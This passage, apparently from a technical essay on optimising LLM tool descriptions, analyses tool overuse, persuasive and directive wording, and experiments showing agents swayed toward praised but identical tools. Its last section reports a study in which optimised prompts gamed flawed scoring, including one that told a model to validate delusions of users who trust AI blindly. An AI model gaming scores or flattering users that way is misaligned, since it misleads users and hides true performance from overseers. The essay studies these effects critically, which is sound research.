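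Anthropic has also changed its advice on tools. It had treated usage examples as the most important thing to give the model, but found that they confine its newest models to a narrower range of attempts. It now recommends putting the guidance into the parameters. For example, a status field in a to-do list tool that accepts only `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed` shows how to use the tool. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that repeated parameter errors might be a reason to add an example. Several of the optimisers described earlier add examples to definitions, so definitions they tuned on older models may now limit newer ones. Forceful wording from the same period can also make newer models call a tool too often.

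Anthropic is reporting on its own tests, and the post doesn't give scores or the number of tasks, so a reader can't tell how large a loss the tests could have missed. If the evaluations check mainly whether the code works, they would also miss a change in the quality of the comments, which is what the old rule was about. Anthropic also still gives some of the guidance elsewhere. It moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills, and it now keeps instructions on using a tool in that tool's description instead of repeating them in the system prompt. The model may therefore rely more on the tool definitions than before.

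Even so, the account describes a problem that any optimisation loop could have. A loop adds a sentence to a tool definition because some model failed without it. When a better model replaces that one, the pass rate may stay high whether or not the sentence still helps, so the developer has no reason to reconsider it unless someone tries deleting it.

### The other tools on the list

Adding a new tool can also make an existing definition misleading. Suppose the description of a company's calendar tool says to use it for any question about a meeting, and this works well because no other tool deals with meetings. Then the company adds a tool that searches minutes. When a user asks what the team decided on Tuesday, the agent follows the calendar tool's unchanged description and opens the calendar instead of searching the minutes.

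Zhou and colleagues used ToolBench descriptions to measure how much the list of tools matters. In the fixed-pool setting, each query comes with its own list of 3 to 15 tools. In the retrieved-pool setting, the search program picks 20 candidates from the full set of about 16,000 tools, using both shared words and similarity of meaning.

The researchers tuned descriptions on fixed pools and tried them in retrieved pools, then tuned descriptions on the retrieved pools directly. They repeated this with three weightings of the search:

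| Weight on shared words / on meaning | F1 gain, tuned on fixed pools (100 tools) | F1 gain, tuned on retrieved pools |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 1.0 | 4.5 (48 tools) |
| 50% / 50% | 0.7 | 3.9 (45 tools) |
| 80% / 20% | 0.4 | 3.7 (43 tools) |

The first column averages over all 100 tools, while the second includes only tools that the search had wrongly retrieved for at least one training query, so each of them had an error to correct. As a rough adjustment, assuming the remaining tools would have gained nothing, tuning on retrieved pools would have gained 1.6 to 2.2 points averaged over all 100 tools, still between two and four times as much as the transferred descriptions gained.

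Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that descriptions tuned for one setting transfer poorly to the other. Descriptions tuned on fixed pools gained only 0.6 to 0.9 points in fixed pools, where F1 on the main set of queries was already about 91%, and they gained about as much in retrieved pools. They lacked the further benefit of making tools easier to find, which tuning on fixed pools can't reward because the tool is always on the list. The study doesn't report how descriptions tuned on retrieved pools perform in fixed ones.

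A clearer reversal appears at the first step of the pipeline, when a model writes a description without feedback on errors. Compared with the original text, these first drafts lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points in fixed pools but raised it by 1.5 to 2.1 points in retrieved pools. The drafts were therefore worth keeping only when a search program selected the tools.

About 30% of the sampled Trace-Free+ descriptions refer to other tools by name. For a game service's trophy lookup tool, Trace-Free+ generated a description that requires the player's ID to come from the `/players` endpoint, which is a separate tool. This helps if the agent has both tools, but if an application offers only the trophy tool, the agent can't follow the instruction.

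A good rewrite of tool descriptions can still help when the list of tools gets longer. In Guo and colleagues' test with up to 150 extra tools, success fell with every set of descriptions, but the fall was 29% smaller with Trace-Free+ than with the originals. Nine tenths of the added tools were chosen at random from unrelated categories. The researchers used this mix because more similar tools would have made the choice so hard that results would hardly have differed between sets of descriptions. The test therefore shows that the rewrites cope with many unrelated tools, but provides much less evidence about how they cope with similar ones.

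### A private tool and a public server

A company might have an internal expenses tool used by only one agent, which runs on one model with a fixed list of other tools. If an odd name or an unusual phrase makes that model file expenses correctly more often, the company should use it. No other model reads the definition, so it doesn't matter that it would confuse other models. This is not overfitting, as long as the tests use the same model and tool list as the employees do.

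The fit lasts until the company replaces the model or changes the list of tools. After that, the old pass rate describes a combination that no longer exists, and some of the text may do harm. Refitting takes little time compared with the original work. PA-Tool needed 8 to 16 seconds to rename all the tools in a benchmark, and Microsoft's pipeline takes minutes. It is harder to tell which sentences state facts about the tool and which someone added for a model the company no longer uses. A company that has kept only the best-scoring text must work this out again. Many companies also run several models at once, with small ones for simple steps. Lee and colleagues recommend separate tool names for each small model or, failing that, names from a larger model of the same family.

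A public MCP server's definitions, by contrast, may be read by many models, each alongside tools that the publisher has never seen. Tuning the text on one popular model would improve a score that covers only some of the users. The prompt studies suggest that the rest might gain a little, gain nothing or do worse. It is safer for the publisher to state facts that hold for every model, such as date formats, limits and what the tool returns. Mentioning other tools is riskier, because an application might leave them out.

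Model-specific wording can still be useful on the user's side of the connection. PA-Tool keeps a table that pairs each original name with the new one. An application could show its model the new names and translate each call back before sending it, so the server would not have to change. The application's developer knows which model and tools it uses and can test them together. However, someone has to redo the table whenever the server changes its tools.

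## Descriptions that make agents call a tool too often

The requests an agent receives in real use can also differ from those in its test suite, even if the model and the list of tools stay the same. Developers write test tasks to find out whether a tool works, so nearly every task in a tool's suite needs that tool. In real use, a given tool is irrelevant to most requests. Wording that makes the agent more likely to call a tool can therefore raise the pass rate but make the agent worse at everyday work, as "Always check the calendar" did for the invented office assistant.

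### What counts as overuse

*Overuse* is calling a tool when the task would have gone as well or better without the call. In a log of tool calls, it can look much like other behaviour:

| Request | What the agent does | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Translate "See you on Friday" | Opens the calendar | Overuse |
| What did the team decide on Tuesday? | Opens the calendar, although the answer is in the minutes | Wrong choice of tool |
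| Am I free at three? | Looks up the same hour twice | Redundant repeat |
| When is my next dental appointment? | Searches this month, finds nothing, and searches the next | Extra work that improves the answer |

Wrong tool choices and redundant repeats also involve calls that the task didn't need, but they are worth counting separately because they have other causes. An agent that opens the calendar instead of the minutes was right to use a tool, and a clearer boundary between the two definitions would help it choose the right one. Repeats often happen because the agent mishandles the first result. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that searched for the current richest person, got several names and ran the same search again. The second month's search for a dental appointment adds a call, but the user gets no answer without it, so it isn't overuse. If an extra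 call improves the answer only slightly, the developer has to decide whether the improvement justifies the call.

To count overuse, a developer needs to know how the task would have gone without the call. Qian and colleagues estimate this by giving a model each question twice, once without tools and once with them. If α is the share of questions that the model answers correctly unaided, and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool when it has one, then

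overuse rate = α × β.

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions unaided, and calls a tool on 60 of those 80, has an overuse rate of 60%.

The formula counts a tool as unnecessary if the model answers correctly once without it, even though a model that gets a sum right six times in ten has good reason to use a calculator. The formula works less well for calendars than for calculators, because a model can't know a user's appointments without checking. If it guesses that the user is free and happens to be right, the formula counts the calendar as unnecessary.

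### How the task mix changes the winner

Suppose a developer must choose between two descriptions of the same tool. With description A, the agent calls the tool on 80% of the requests that need it and on 5% of those that don't. With description B, the figures are 95% and 30%. The score is the share of requests on which the agent decides correctly whether to call. If a share *p* of requests needs the tool, the scores are

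A: 0.80*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*)

B: 0.95*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*)

| Requests that need the tool | Score with A | Score with B | Share of B's calls that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the suite) | 81.5% | 92.5% | 3% |
| 62.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 16% |
| 20% (real use) | 92.0% | 75.0% | 56% |

Description B scores 15 points higher on requests that need the tool and 25 points lower on the rest, so the two descriptions tie when 62.5% of requests need the tool. B scores much higher on the test suite but 17 points lower in real use, where more than half of the agent's calls are unnecessary.

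The suite also determines which failures the optimiser reads about. With description A, the agent misses 36 needed calls in the suite for every needless call it makes. The optimiser therefore reads almost entirely about missed calls, and will write text that encourages more calls. In real use, the agent makes the two errors equally often with description A.

F1, the score that Microsoft's pipeline uses, also depends on the mix. On the suite, B has an F1 of 96% and A has 89%. In real use, B has 60% and A has 80%.

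Grading only the final answer makes the problem worse. Suppose a missed call always leads to a wrong answer and a needless call never does. B then beats A whatever share of requests need the tool. Even when only 20% do, B scores 99% and A scores 96%. Adding tasks that don't need the tool, a remedy discussed later, therefore achieves little unless the grader also checks for needless calls.

The comparison so far treats a missed call and a needless call as equally bad, which is often wrong. A missed call may give the user a false answer, while a needless one may use a second and a few tokens. When 20% of requests need the tool, B is the better description if a needless call does less than 15% as much harm as a missed one. A quick read-only lookup might meet that condition, but a tool that sends messages or exposes private records probably wouldn't. Calling a tool more often is sometimes the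 right choice, but neither F1 nor the pass rate is enough to identify those cases.

### Pushy descriptions for skills

Anthropic has deliberately encouraged agents to use skills more often. Its skill-creator is a skill that helps people write and test other skills. A copy of its instructions, *skill-creator.md*, says that Claude currently tends to "undertrigger" skills, or fail to use them when they would help. The instructions therefore recommend making descriptions "a little bit pushy".

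Pushier wording in a skill's description is reasonable if an agent rarely opens the skill when it would help. It becomes riskier as the number of skills grows, because each skill is relevant to a smaller share of requests. Suppose a skill is relevant to 20 of every 1,000 requests, and pushier wording makes the agent open it for three more of those 20. If a false trigger is as bad as a missed one, three more false triggers among the other 980 requests would cancel the gain. That would raise the false-trigger rate by only 0.3 percentage points. If a false trigger does a tenth as much harm, an increase of about 3 points would cancel the gain.

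Skill-creator can also tune descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a skill triggers when it shouldn't if its description is too broad, and never triggers if the description is too narrow. The program checks the current description against sample prompts and suggests edits to reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic ran it on its document-creation skills and reports better triggering on five of six public ones.

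The announcement doesn't give the scores, the number of prompts, or whether Anthropic tested on prompts that the program hadn't used for tuning. Five out of six is also weak evidence by itself, because if tuning did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five would rise about 11% of the time. The result also doesn't show whether the gain came from fewer missed triggers or fewer false ones, and that distinction matters most for overuse.

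An outside guide, mcp-methods' *Writing Effective Skills*, repeats the advice to be a bit pushy but adds that a description should also name cases the skill is not for. Its example is Anthropic's skill for Word documents, whose description excludes PDFs, spreadsheets and Google Docs. Such exclusions can offset some of the pushiness where confusion is most likely. They help less with requests unrelated to documents, since no description can list everything a skill is not for.

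Anthropic's prompting guidance warns that phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", which developers added because earlier models called tools too rarely, can make newer models call them too often. The advice on skills can still hold, because a little pushiness is milder than an order in capital letters, and a model may underuse skills while overusing tools. But both pieces of advice are based on how particular models behave, so an order that an optimiser added for an older model could make its replacement overuse the tool.

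### Fuller descriptions and longer runs

Wording can make an agent do more without being forceful. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. They had three language models grade each description for qualities such as a clear purpose, guidance on when to use the tool and a statement of its limits, and found at least one fault in 97.1% of them. PayPal's official server, for instance, describes one tool only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

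The researchers then tested how fuller descriptions affect agents, using 202 tools from 18 servers and the 231 tasks of MCP-Universe, a benchmark that includes financial analysis, navigation and web search. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new text from the grading criteria and from records of trial calls the researchers had set up by hand. No optimiser selected the descriptions by pass rate, so the results show the effect of fuller text alone.

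Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points across four models, but the number of steps per task rose by a median of 67.46%. A step is roughly one call to the language model, so steps are not the same as tool calls. The last column below divides the average number of steps by the success rate:

| Model | Success, original → fuller | Steps per task, original → fuller | Steps per completed task, original → fuller |
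|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 | 29 → 27 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 | 39 → 54 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 | 30 → 59 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 | 61 → 33 |

GPT-4.1's extra steps seem to have been needed. With the fuller descriptions, it took 54% more steps per task but completed 62% more tasks, so it used slightly fewer steps per completed task. GLM-4.5 is the best candidate for overuse, since its steps doubled and its success hardly changed. It could not run one of the six domains with the fuller descriptions. In the other five, the published percentages correspond to 54 completed tasks out of 198 with the original descriptions and 56 with the fuller ones.

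The design makes it hard to attribute these differences to the descriptions. Hasan and colleagues ran both versions only with Qwen3-Next. For the other three models, they reused the original-description results from the study that introduced the benchmark, because rerunning it was too expensive. The live services or the test software may have changed since then. In the one comparison under the same conditions, success rose and the average number of steps fell by 26%. However, Qwen3-Next received a shorter version of the new descriptions, without examples or explanations of the parameters, because its context window was too small. The 67% increase therefore comes entirely from the comparisons with older results.

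The paper also reports that success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain (16.67%). In three of the four, the drop corresponds to a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed five fewer of the 55 web-search tasks, but the researchers had also switched to a different search server for that domain. These results are only weak evidence that fuller descriptions sometimes do harm.

Scores for partly completed tasks are another way to judge the extra steps. Each task has one or more automatic checks, and an agent can pass some of them without completing the task. The paper gives this breakdown for three models, which passed more checks on between 41% and 55% of the tasks where they took more steps. On one navigation task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8. The task still counted as a failure, but the extra steps were useful work by the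 definition of overuse.

The remaining 45% to 59% of the longer runs brought no measured improvement. Some of their steps were probably wasted, but an agent can also make a sensible attempt at a hard task and fail. The breakdown also shows more steps on 74% of Qwen3-Next's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.5-step fall in the model's average. For both to be true of the same pairs of runs, the other 26% of tasks would need to have shortened by more than 12 steps on average.

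The researchers also tested descriptions with only some kinds of information. Given just the tool's purpose and guidance on using it, GPT-4.1 completed 67.5% of financial tasks, compared with 57.5% with the full text. On navigation tasks, it completed 20%, compared with 31%. This comparison covers only success rates, so it doesn't show whether guidance on when to use a tool also causes the longer runs.

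The study also cannot detect the kind of overuse in the translation example. MCP-Universe tests how well agents work with MCP tools, so its results provide little evidence about whether the fuller descriptions would also lead agents to call tools for requests that need none. A developer could find out by adding such requests. For the longer runs, the developer could limit the agent to its old number of steps and see how much of the improvement in success remains.

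### Needless calls with ordinary wording

Agents overuse tools even when nobody has tuned the descriptions to encourage it. Qian and colleagues measured overuse by two small, old models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The rate was 66% for Llama 3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. Mistral's rate was lower partly because it could solve fewer problems unaided, which limits how high its rate can go. In a separate test without tools, Llama solved 82% of the problems and Mistral 51%. If those figures also apply here, Llama used a tool on about 80% of the problems it could have solved alone, and Mistral on about 60%.

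The researchers also gave 50 problems that needed no tools to two agent systems built on GPT models, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls, 35 of them to its file system, sometimes to save results it had already saved. AgentGPT made 16, including calls to a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer. Both took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

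Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested 16 models on GSM8K with and without a Python interpreter. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of eight unaided attempts. With the tool available, 14 of the 16 models did worse on their simple problems. The table shows some of the results, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's scores and problem counts:

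| Model | Simple problems, without → with tool | Calls per simple problem | All problems, without tool | All problems, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 0.44 | 36.4% | 69.7% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9% → 96.9% | 1.20 | 82.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 88.6% → 39.4% | 0.70 | 77.3% | 34.2% |

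The scores on simple problems exaggerate the harm, because the researchers seem to have sorted the problems by the same unaided scores that they then compared with the tool-assisted ones. Some problems count as simple only because the model got lucky without the tool, and its score on those would tend to fall on a second try even if it still had no tool. The scores on all problems avoid this bias and still fall for 13 of the 15 models for which the paper gives problem counts, so the harm is real in this test. Claude Haiku 4.5's large gain may reflect a fault in the unaided runs, because its unaided score of 36% on school arithmetic is surprisingly low for such a model.

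Overuse may not explain all of the harm. GPT-5.2 made only one call for every ten simple problems, yet its score fell by 4.3 points. If the calls alone caused that drop, more than two fifths of the attempts with a call would have had to change from right to wrong. For GLM-4.6, which made 0.09 calls per problem and lost 5 points, more than half would have had to change. Some of the loss probably comes from having the tool available, perhaps because its instructions distract the model or change how it writes the answer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessary context from the calls, but they don't separate attempts that made a call from those that didn't.

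The models were also poor at choosing when to call a tool. The six large commercial and open models in the paper's "frontier" group averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per hard one, although the tool raised their average score on hard problems from 16% to 46%. In another test, where every listed tool was irrelevant to the request, the strongest models made no call about 80% of the time, and open models 62.5% of the time.

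Models can also call a tool too rarely. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o a tool for asking the user questions and sent it requests that left out two to four details. GPT-4o averaged 1.17 tool calls per request and often failed to find out what the user wanted. A developer who saw this would have good reason to encourage more calls.

### What training contributes and what wording contributes

One cause of overuse is training that rewards only correct answers. Zeng and colleagues express the decision to call a tool as a comparison. A call is worth making if

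increase in the probability of a correct answer > λ × extra cost / *R*,

where *R* is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. If training ignores cost, λ is zero and even a tiny increase in the chance of success justifies a call. An optimiser that scores tool definitions by pass rate alone also sets λ to zero, but it changes the text instead of the model's weights.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the number of rounds of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. At least some of the extra calls were useful, because the trained model scored 40% on the 2024 examination, compared with 10% for the original model. The researchers then continued training, but subtracted 0.05 from the reward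 for a correct answer for each call. Averaged over three tests, calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. The model could therefore omit about two thirds of its calls with little loss of accuracy, which is more direct evidence of overuse than a high number of calls.

Ignoring cost can't explain calls that make the answer worse, so Zeng and colleagues also propose that models underestimate what they know. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved unaided in more than 90% of 1,024 attempts. Training can also reduce overuse. Qian and colleagues trained models on worked examples that explained at each step whether a tool was necessary. The overuse rate on GSM8K fell from 66% to 38% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 30% to 16% for Mistral-7B. On harder mathematics problems, though, Llama's rate stayed at about 35%.

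Neither study varied the tool's description, so neither can show how much overuse the wording causes. Other experiments, including the Netflix study, show that wording can greatly change how often agents call tools. In an experiment on persuasive text, adding one sentence multiplied a tool's use. But a change in the number of calls isn't necessarily a change in overuse, and these experiments did not measure how training affects the result.

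Dividing overuse into a share for training and a share for wording may not even be possible, because each can change the effect of the other. Suppose a developer measures how often two models call a tool on requests that don't need it. These figures are invented:

| | Plain description | Forceful description |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 6% |
| Newer model | 5% | 30% |

The older model starts at 2%. Changing only the model adds 3 points, and changing only the description adds 4. Changing both adds 28 points, 21 more than the two separate effects combined. Those 21 points appear only when the newer model is given the forceful description, so they can't be attributed to either change alone. Anthropic's warning about orders in capital letters describes this kind of interaction.

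To measure this, researchers would have to test several models with several descriptions of the same tool, on requests that need the tool and requests that don't. None of the studies discussed here does so. A developer with one model and one tool can simply check whether needless calls remain common with a plain description. If they do, most of the problem lies with the model. If they become common only after an optimiser has rewritten the description, the developer can search the saved versions for the sentence responsible.

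## Persuasive and instruction-like text in tool definitions

When a sentence in a tool definition makes an agent overuse the tool, it is often an order, such as "Always check the calendar". Praise for a tool can also make an agent call it more often, and some sentences that look like orders state useful facts. A developer reviewing an optimised definition therefore needs a way to distinguish useful facts from text that encourages overuse.

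### Four kinds of sentence

| Kind | Example | What the model gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "Returns at most 50 rows" | A property of the tool |
| Conditional guidance | "Use for dates after 2020" | The requests that the tool suits |
| Directive | "Always call this first" | An order that applies whatever the request |
| Promotional | "The most effective tool" | Praise without information on what the tool does |

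*Directive text* tells the model what to do rather than describing what the tool does. *Promotional text* praises the tool without explaining what it does. A single sentence can do both, as in "This is the best search tool, so always use it."

Conditional guidance turns into directive text as its condition widens. "Use for dates after 2020" limits the tool to certain requests. "Use for any request with a date" also covers a request to translate "See you on Friday", and "Use for every request" has no condition. An optimiser can widen the condition a few words at a time without any single edit appearing to turn guidance into a directive.

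### Two tests for doubtful sentences

Many real sentences don't fit neatly into the table. To sort them, it helps to ask whether each one would be true whichever model read it, and whether it governs behaviour beyond this tool.

An order is neither true nor false, so the first question applies to the claim that would justify it. "Use for dates after 2020" is justified if the tool's data begin in 2021, which doesn't depend on the model. "Always call this first" would be justified if every task went better when the agent started with this tool, which is false for a translation. The two questions give less obvious answers for these sentences:

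| Sentence | True whichever model reads it? | Governs behaviour beyond this tool? |
|---|---|---|
| "Call `get_user` before this" | Depends on the tool's code | Yes, it requires a call to another tool |
| "Don't add the current year to a query" | The reason is true for all models, but only some need the reminder | No |
| "Ask the user before deleting anything" | Yes, if deletions are permanent | Yes, it also covers other tools' deletions |
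| "Quicker than web search for company documents" | Yes, if someone has measured it | Yes, it affects the use of web search |
| "Keep every answer to one sentence" | No | Yes, it affects every reply |

The instruction "Call `get_user` before this" in a tool definition could mean two things. The tool may fail unless `get_user` has opened a session, in which case every model has to make the call every time and the instruction states a fact about the software. More often, the tool just needs a user ID, and an agent that follows the instruction makes a needless call if the ID is already in the conversation. "Requires a user ID, which `get_user` returns" gives the same information and lets the agent skip that call. Either wording can still mislead an agent that doesn't have `get_user`.

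The sentence about deletion only needs a narrower scope. "Deletions are permanent, so confirm with the user before calling this tool" keeps the protection without affecting other tools. The comparison with web search is harder to judge. A company that gives its agent both tools has to explain which one to use, and a measured difference in speed is a good reason to prefer one. An outside publisher that writes the same sentence is making a claim about a competitor, and may not have tested that claim in the user's setting.

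A sentence that fails a test isn't necessarily bad. If it helps only one model, the developer should test it again when the model changes. If it governs behaviour beyond the tool, someone responsible for the whole agent should approve it, because the agent reads the definition on every request, even when it doesn't call the tool.

Companies that run public tool directories have adopted similar rules. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid tool names such as `pick_me` and `best`, descriptions that try to make the model choose a tool over another plugin's, and advice to use a tool more broadly than the user's intent warrants. They also forbid comparisons with other products, even true ones. Anthropic's *Review criteria* tell publishers to "describe what the tool does, and don't tell Claude how to behave", which contrasts with the company's advice to make skill descriptions a little pushy. Both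 companies still require descriptions to cover when to use the tool. These rules apply only to tools listed in the directories. An optimiser given only the pass rate doesn't account for the rules, so it could produce a definition that the directory rejects.

### Pressure without an intention to persuade

An optimiser can write persuasive text without any aim to persuade, because it keeps whatever wording raises the score. Suppose it tries adding one sentence at a time to the invented calendar tool's description, with which the assistant passed 26 of 40 tasks:

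| Added sentence | Kind | Tasks passed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| "Events created in the last minute may be missing." | Factual | 26 |
| "Times are in the user's own time zone." | Factual | 28 |
| "Use for questions about meetings or free time." | Conditional guidance | 33 |
| "Always check the calendar before answering." | Directive | 37 |

The optimiser keeps the last sentence. The warning about recent events could save a user from a double booking, but it doesn't raise the score because no task tests it. The time zone helps the agent complete two more tasks by giving it information it lacked, while the instruction adds eleven by making the agent open the calendar more often. The score counts only completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether a gain came from better information or from pressure to use the tool.

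The failed runs also push the rewriting model in this direction. If the agent didn't open the calendar in most of them, the most direct fix is an order to open it. The model has probably also seen many such orders in human-written prompts.

Promotional text should arise under different conditions, because praise helps most when tools compete. If a developer scores a whole set of tools on tasks that cover all of them, praise that draws requests away from the right tool lowers the score on other tasks. But if a publisher tunes one tool against fixed rivals and measures how often the agent picks it, praise raises the score whenever it wins a request. When the publisher also earns money from each call, this becomes the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. We therefore expect more orders from loops that score task success and more praise from publishers who compete for calls. None of the studies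 of tool definitions discussed here tested this prediction. Guo and colleagues found statements about when to use the tool in 97% of their rewritten descriptions, but that count doesn't separate conditional guidance from orders.

Developers' advice to each other doesn't always mention the risk. In *Can app metadata and tool descriptions improve how ChatGPT discovers tools*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant answering ManuelDario's question recommended letting models write the descriptions and then "hill-climbing" on many tests, which means keeping each change that raises the score. A developer who followed this advice literally would keep the order in the calendar example.

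### One sentence against an identical tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much wording can influence an agent's choice between tools that work the same way. They took 258 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with the one tool it needs, and added a second copy of that tool with an edited description. The two tools' names differed only in a final digit.

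The order of the tools matters a great deal in such a test. Given two copies with the same description, GPT-4.1 made correct calls to the first on 80.2% of requests and to the second on 13.6%, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B never made a correct call to the second. The researchers therefore ran each request twice, once in each order, so that position favoured neither copy overall. The table shows how many requests led to correct use of the edited copy for each one that led to correct use of the original:

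| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Urging: call it "whenever possible" | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Praise: "the most effective function for this purpose" | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The praise and the urging in one sentence | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
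| The last four, with longer text and "Trusted by OpenAI" | 12.2 | 11.2 |

One sentence of praise and urging thus led to a tool being used more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical one. For GPT-4.1, this ratio understates the effect because the model sometimes called both copies. It used the edited copy correctly on 78.3% of requests and at least one of the two on 78.9%, so the original was the only copy it used correctly on 0.6% of requests, or about 3 of the 516 runs.

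The praise did not help the user. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy of the tool correctly on 81.0% of requests when the two descriptions were identical, slightly more than when one included the praise. A usage example could help a model write a correct call, but adding one increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool far less than adding an unsupported claim about maintenance.

Across ten models, 81.8% of requests led to a correct call to the copy whose description added praise and urging, and 7.3% led to a correct call to the original. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most susceptible to the added praise and urging and never called the original correctly. Reasoning before choosing a tool therefore does not guarantee resistance to this kind of text.

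The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, so the results show that an optimiser would gain from such text when tools compete, but not that it would find it. Every request needed one of the two tools, so the experiment didn't test whether praise causes calls when no tool is necessary. Because the copies were identical, choosing the praised one didn't harm the user. The harm would come when the praised tool is worse than its rival. The outcome would then depend on how much a model weighs praise against a real difference in function, which the experiment couldn't measure with identical tools. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

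Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve the problem. Nothing forces a description to match what the tool does, so a model that ignored praise still couldn't verify the remaining claims. This is a good argument against relying on descriptions alone, but resistance to praise would still help. If "the most effective function" no longer gets a tool called, its publisher has to make a specific claim, which someone can check against the code.

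### Clear descriptions also win

Models can also call a tool more often because its description is better. *From Docs to Descriptions*, a study of MCP servers' texts, compared groups of five real servers that did roughly the same job, in ten fields such as file systems, calendars and databases. In each group, the researchers corrected one server's description and left the other four unchanged. They fixed errors, stated the tool's purpose and when to use it, documented the parameters and results, and removed clutter. Over 1,000 requests, GPT-4o mini chose the corrected server 72% of the time, ranging from 65% to 81% by field.

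The other four servers shared the remaining 28%, or 7% each on average. The corrected server received about ten times as many calls as its average rival, which is in the same range as the ratios that praise and urging produced against an identical tool. A developer therefore can't infer manipulation from a large share of calls. The figures come from different models and contests, so they don't show whether clarity or praise works better.

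The researchers compare the 72% with 20%, the share each server would get if the model chose evenly, but they don't report how often the model chose the same servers before the correction. A server that already got 40% of the calls would have gained much less than the comparison suggests. The researchers also gave the tools random names so that names wouldn't affect the choice, but they don't describe shuffling the order of the servers. Order had a large effect in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues.

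The corrected text is also not purely factual, because the study's standard calls for a description to define when the agent should prefer the tool to others. "Prefer this tool for files over 10 MB" would meet that standard, and so would "Prefer this tool for files" if the standard were read loosely. Some of the advantage may therefore come from guidance that is close to an order.

In a separate test, the researchers varied one quality of the description at a time:

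| Quality | Chosen when poor | Chosen when good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose and conditions of use | 6.2% | 17.8% |
| Accuracy | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| Completeness | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Conciseness | 9.1% | 10.6% |

The result for accuracy is odd, because a model that chooses tools by their descriptions can't see the code and so can't tell which descriptions are accurate. The accurate ones must have won because of something visible in the text, perhaps because they were more specific. A confident, specific description that was wrong might have done just as well. The test therefore supports writing specific descriptions, but it doesn't show that honesty itself makes a description more likely to be chosen.

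The study measured only which server the model chose, not whether it then completed the task. To find out whether a rise in calls is good for users, a developer has to read the new sentences and check whether the additional calls improve the results.

### An exploit written in plain words

Reading the new sentences can be informative, at least in system prompts. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint. In the second, simulated users described dubious beliefs, and the score rewarded agreement only with users who had previously followed AI advice without checking it. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work, and this criticism could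 lead the grader to lower its score.

GEPA's optimised prompts stated the exploits explicitly. One prompt for the second task instructed the model to look through its stored memories of the user. If the user consulted professionals or verified facts, the model should debunk the belief. If the user acted on "blind trust", it should confirm that the belief was real and support it with technical language.

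Most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation of the scoring described that exploitation. The researchers also trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. When those models exploited the scoring at similar rates, their written reasoning mentioned it less consistently than the prompts did.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete any passages in the prompts that described an exploit. This generally lowered the score that GEPA had optimised, made the model exploit the flaw less often, and raised a separate score for what the researchers actually wanted. The prompts had therefore also contained legitimate improvements, which survived the deletion.

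Tool definitions should be readable in the same way. GEPA also works on them, as in the Netflix study, and there is no reason for its rewriting model to write in code. A hundred-word description is also quicker to read than most optimised system prompts.

But the researchers in this experiment had planted the flaws and knew what an exploit would look like, which a developer usually doesn't. An instruction to validate delusions looks wrong to almost anyone, whereas "Always check the calendar before answering" looks like sensible advice unless the reader knows that the suite contains no translation tasks. Even when an instruction is written in plain language, the developer still has to work out where it will do harm.

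Some exploits also survived in less obvious wording. After one deletion, the prompt still described the model as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and this phrase was enough to make the model copy the hinted answer more often. A person reviewing a tool definition could easily approve something similar because it sounds harmless.

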